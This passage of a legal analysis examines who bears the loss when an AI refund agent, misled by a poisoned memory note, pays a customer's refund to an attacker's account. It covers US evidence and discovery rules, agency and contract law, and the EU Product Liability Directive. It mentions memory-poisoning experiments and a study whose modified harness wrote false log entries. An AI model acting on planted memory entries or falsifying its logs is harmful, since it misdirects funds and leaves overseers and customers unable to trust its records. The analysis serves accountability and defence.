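In US federal courts, the party that offers a record must authenticate it, which means showing that the record is what that party claims. The standard is low. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the shop needs only enough evidence to support a finding that this is its agent's log. It has several ways to provide this:

- Rule 901(b)(9) allows it to describe the system that produced the log and show that the system gives accurate results.
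- Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to certify the system in writing, so that no witness has to appear.
- Rule 902(14) allows a similar certificate for copied data, typically based on matching hashes.

A certificate covers only authenticity. Furman (2026), a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, notes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the other side can still object that certified computer output is unreliable. Matching hashes would prove that the copy in court is identical to the file on the shop's server, but the customer has no reason to dispute that.

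A court would almost certainly admit the log, but the log shows only that the agent requested a payment to the account on file. The shop also needs to show that the customer supplied the account number, and for that it would have to offer note 88 as a record of what she told the agent. Courts generally admit a party's own statements against her, but the shop would first need some evidence that she made this one. The note is weak evidence of that, because the developer's software or anyone with access to the memory host could also have written it.

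A dispute over $4,000 would probably go to a small-claims court, where judges often apply the rules of evidence loosely. The federal rules would matter more if the attacker had changed hundreds of notes and the customers sued together.

### Proposed Rule 707 and the draft rule on deepfakes

These rules were written for ordinary computer records, and some lawyers think AI has exposed a gap in them. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's summary of the gap. Experts who rely on an AI tool have to show that it is reliable, but no rule squarely stops an ordinary witness from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

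Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the standards for expert testimony to AI output that a party offers without an expert. Furman's committee published a first version for comment in August 2025. Most commentators thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed on whether a party should always need an expert to explain the system. The committee's redraft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead. It would ordinarily require an expert but would make exceptions for other proof, such as convincing validation tests, and it would require the party to notify the other side.

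Rule 707 is not law and may never be. The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the redraft and to consult technology experts first. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

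Even if adopted, Rule 707 would probably not apply to the shop's log. It covers output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, and reporting that a program requested a payment takes no expertise. The rule could apply if the shop had a model analyse the log and then offered the model's conclusion that the customer must have supplied the account number. The draft's explanatory note would then have the court consider "what records the system keeps, what is deleted", and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. An agent that doesn't save the text of the memories it reads would do badly on that test.

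The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), to hold in reserve. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would have to present evidence sufficient to support that claim. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The committee sees no need for the rule yet, partly because few courts have faced the problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

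This draft would not help the customer much either. The rule would not apply if the attacker typed a new account number into note 88 without using generative AI. Even if the attacker did use it, the customer would need evidence of fabrication before the shop had to prove anything, and that evidence disappeared a month before she complained.

### Evidence that nobody kept

Courts can penalize a party for losing evidence, but the timing in this dispute protects the shop:

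```
day 0     agent pays the wrong account
day 30    memory host and model provider delete their records
day 60    customer complains
```

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic information. It applies only if a party should have preserved the information because it expected or was involved in litigation, failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harmed the other side, the court can order measures to repair that harm. The court can presume that the lost information was unfavourable, or decide the case against the party that lost it, only if that party intended to keep the information from the other side.

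On day 30 the shop had no reason to expect a lawsuit, so it had no duty under this rule to save anything. The rule also covers only information that existed and was then lost. The harness never copied the note's text into the shop's log, and a court cannot treat a record that was never made as lost. The EU AI Act's logging duties would not fill this gap in Europe, because a refund agent is not a high-risk system.

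From day 60 the shop has to preserve whatever remains, including the current text of note 88 and the payment service's confirmation. If it lets the memory host overwrite the note after that, a court could order measures to repair the harm to the customer, but only if the shop had control over the data. The customer should also ask the memory host and the model provider to preserve their records immediately, since they are not parties to the case and may otherwise keep deleting them on schedule.

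Rule 37(e) thus gives operators an awkward incentive to record less. A shop that records every memory its agent reads risks a penalty if it deletes some of those records after a complaint, a risk it could have avoided by never keeping them. Poor logging can still cost the shop money, because it may have to prove that it paid the right person.

### The customer's claim against the shop

Contract law gives the customer her best claim, and she may not need to prove forgery. The shop owes her $4,000. Someone who pays the wrong person generally still owes the debt, and in US and English courts the debtor has to prove payment. The shop can prove that $4,000 left its account, but it must also prove that the money reached her or went to an account she had chosen. It cannot prove either from its log, so her main risk is that a judge accepts "account on file", together with her name on the account,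 as proof.

The shop could point to a clause in its terms that makes customers responsible for the account details it holds. Such a clause is reasonable when a customer mistypes her own number, but much harder to justify when a stranger inserted the number. Consumer law in the EU and the UK also limits unfair terms.

The shop also can't blame the agent as if it were a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's rules did not allow this, and it refused to pay. The airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation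 and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Moffatt's case was easier to prove than the customer's because he had a screenshot of the conversation and didn't need Air Canada's records. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The customer has a message saying that her refund was on its way, which helps show that the shop owed her the money but not which account the agent used. The tribunal's decision also doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned false advice that Moffatt had relied on, whereas the customer lost money without relying on anything the agent told her.

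More general law supports the same conclusion. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US agency law (the rules on when one person's acts bind another), treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so a program cannot itself be a legal agent. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. An employer can sometimes escape responsibility for an employee who acted outside the job, but a shop has a weaker argument that its software exceeded its authority, especially if the shop gave that software the power to make payments.

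Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The shop could still argue that the attacker or the memory host was at fault.

The closest existing cases involve email fraud. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker took over a car dealer's email account and sent false payment instructions to a buyer, which wired about $736,000 to the hacker. A US appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the dealer or the buyer had been in a better position to prevent the fraud. This approach would favor the customer, who had no access to note 88 and no warning that it had changed. The shop could have asked her to confirm the account before sending $4,000.

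### Passing the loss to the suppliers

If the shop has to pay the customer, it will have spent $8,000 on a $4,000 refund and will want to recover the difference. The attacker is clearly liable for fraud, but a judgment against someone nobody can find is worthless, so the shop would have to seek the money from the developer, the memory host or the model provider.

The shop's rights against them depend mainly on its contracts. Software suppliers commonly exclude indirect losses and cap their liability at the fees a customer has paid over a set period. Suppose the memory host charges $20 a month and caps its liability at 12 months of fees. The shop could recover at most $240, even if it proved that the host's poor security let the attacker in. A large retailer might negotiate a higher cap for payment data, but a small shop usually has to accept the standard terms.

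The shop must also prove a breach, which is difficult without the access records that the host deleted. In a claim against the developer, the shop could argue that a competent payment agent would check an account number from an unprotected note before paying it. The shop would not need evidence of how the attacker got in to make this argument. Its strength depends on what the developer promised, and if the contract promised only to provide the software "as is", the shop would have little to enforce.

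The case against the model provider is weaker. The model used an account number from its context, as the developer had designed it to do, and nothing in the text would have revealed the forgery.

The customer could try to sue these companies directly for negligence. She has no contract with them, so the caps might not bind her. But courts in the US and England are generally reluctant to award negligence damages for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or property damage. They make exceptions, such as for someone who relies on a careless statement, as Moffatt did, but the memory host made no statement to the customer, and she may not have known it existed. German law also restricts such claims, while French law is more open to them.

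One US case has tested whether a supplier can be directly liable for a task that another company delegated to it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in 2024 allowed a job applicant to proceed with a claim that Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers using it. The claim relied on anti-discrimination laws that expressly cover an employer's agents, and a customer with a missing refund has no comparable statute.

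### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products and extends the EU's earlier rules to software. The law firm Covington (2025) explains that the directive covers AI and that claimants do not have to prove fault.

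The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith reports that a correction changed this date from 9 December. Member states must update their own laws by 9 December, and Faegre Drinker said in June that many had made little progress. An agent already on the market generally stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it.

Several provisions seem well suited to this dispute:

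- Software counts as a product even if customers use it online, so the developer is a manufacturer. The memory service can count as a component, and its provider can be liable if a defect in the component makes the agent defective.
- Under Article 9, a claimant who shows that her claim is plausible can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective.
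- Article 10 also helps claimants who face excessive difficulty because a product is technically complex. If they show that a defect or its causal role is likely, the court presumes it. The defendant can rebut this presumption.
- Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because a third party, such as an attacker, contributed to the harm.
- Manufacturers cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract.

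Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes the directive's rules on access to evidence and its presumptions as new procedural mechanisms. For a customer without access to an agent's records, these could matter more than not having to prove fault.

The customer would probably still recover nothing, because the directive covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. She lost $4,000, but she was not injured and her belongings were not damaged. Under the directive's preamble, pure economic loss like hers does not create liability on its own.

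Her lawyer might argue that the attacker caused the $4,000 loss by corrupting data, namely her account number. The directive covers material losses that follow from corrupted data, but it excludes data used for professional purposes, and the shop used the note to run its business. The argument would be stronger if the agent were her own personal assistant and the attacker had changed an entry in her private list of payees. No court has yet ruled on this point under the new directive.

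The shop cannot recover its loss under the directive either. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers damage to natural persons, which excludes companies.

The result would be different if someone had been hurt. In the MINJA experiments on shared memory, false entries led an agent to confuse one patient's records with another's. If such an entry caused a hospital's agent to recommend the wrong drug and the patient became ill, the patient could claim compensation and demand records from the agent's developer.

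Even then, the disclosure rule covers only evidence the defendant has. If a developer's harness never saved the text of the memories, the developer would have nothing to disclose, and failing to produce the text would not trigger the first presumption. The patient would have to rely on the presumption for technically complex cases, which requires her to show that a defect was likely.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to cover claims based on fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 after member states and Parliament failed to agree on it. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The refund agent is not high-risk, so the customer could not have obtained evidence this way, and the presumption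 would have applied only if a court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove. She would also have had to prove fault, and whether she could claim for pure economic loss would still have depended on national law.

### Three proposals for allocating the loss

Under existing law, the customer has a good claim against the shop, and the shop will often be unable to pass the loss on. People disagree about whether this outcome is right. The three approaches below are proposals for what the law should be, although existing rules already contain parts of each.

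The first approach puts the loss on the operator, as the party in control. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, argue that people should not owe a lower duty of care because they use an AI agent instead of a human one. If a human clerk had sent the refund to a stranger, the shop would still owe the customer her money. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), an expert group that advised the European Commission went further, proposing that whoever controls the risk of a technology and benefits from its operation should be liable without fault. The proposal was mainly for technologies that can cause significant harm in public spaces, so it probably would not cover a refund agent.

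This approach works well for the customer, who has to deal with only one company and doesn't have to explain how its software works. But making the shop pay does little to fix the flaw unless the shop can switch suppliers or negotiate better terms, because it cannot inspect the memory host's security or rewrite the harness.

The second approach puts the loss on the party that could have prevented it most cheaply, an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). That party is often the developer, because one change to the harness would protect every shop that uses the agent. The developer could program the harness to compare each payee with the shop's own customer records, or to refuse payments based on untrusted notes, as MemLineage does. But the memory host or the shop might have been able to prevent this loss more cheaply, depending on how the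 attacker got in.

The third approach shifts the burden of proof. The same expert group proposed requiring producers to build logging into a technology when its records are typically essential for establishing what went wrong. If the records are missing, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to them, the court would presume whatever the records were needed to prove. An operator that had to pay because of this presumption could recover the money from a producer that had failed to include logging.

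In the hypothetical dispute, the court would presume that the number in note 88 did not come from the customer. The shop would pay her and claim the money back from the developer, whose harness did not save the note's text. Unlike Rule 37(e) and the disclosure rule in the Product Liability Directive, this proposal also covers records that were never made. The table shows who would bear the loss under each approach, depending on how the attacker got in.

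| How the attacker got in | Operator in control | Party able to prevent the flaw | Party with the poor log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop employee exposed the key to the memory store | Shop | Shop | Shop, then developer |
| The memory host had a security flaw | Shop | Memory host | Shop, then developer |
| The harness saved a stranger's message in the customer's note | Shop | Developer | Shop, then developer |

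The second approach gives the most sensible answer in each row, but a court has to know which row applies, and here the evidence for that is gone. The third approach is useful when that evidence is missing, but it can be unfair. If a shop employee exposed the key, the developer pays for the shop's mistake. The developer could protect itself by having the harness save the text of each note it reads, which would at least show when the account number changed.

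A burden of proof based on missing records has a more serious weakness, because it favors an operator whose log looks complete. If the shop's log had falsely recorded the customer supplying the attacker's account number, nothing would appear to be missing, and the presumption would not help her. The modified harness in the Hearsay study wrote false entries of this kind. The presumption would also have to apply when nobody outside the operator's control could have detected a false or altered entry. The shop could avoid the presumption by sending the customer a signed confirmation of her account details when she first gave them and whenever they changed. She would then have her own evidence, as Moffatt did, and might have noticed the new account number before the agent paid it.
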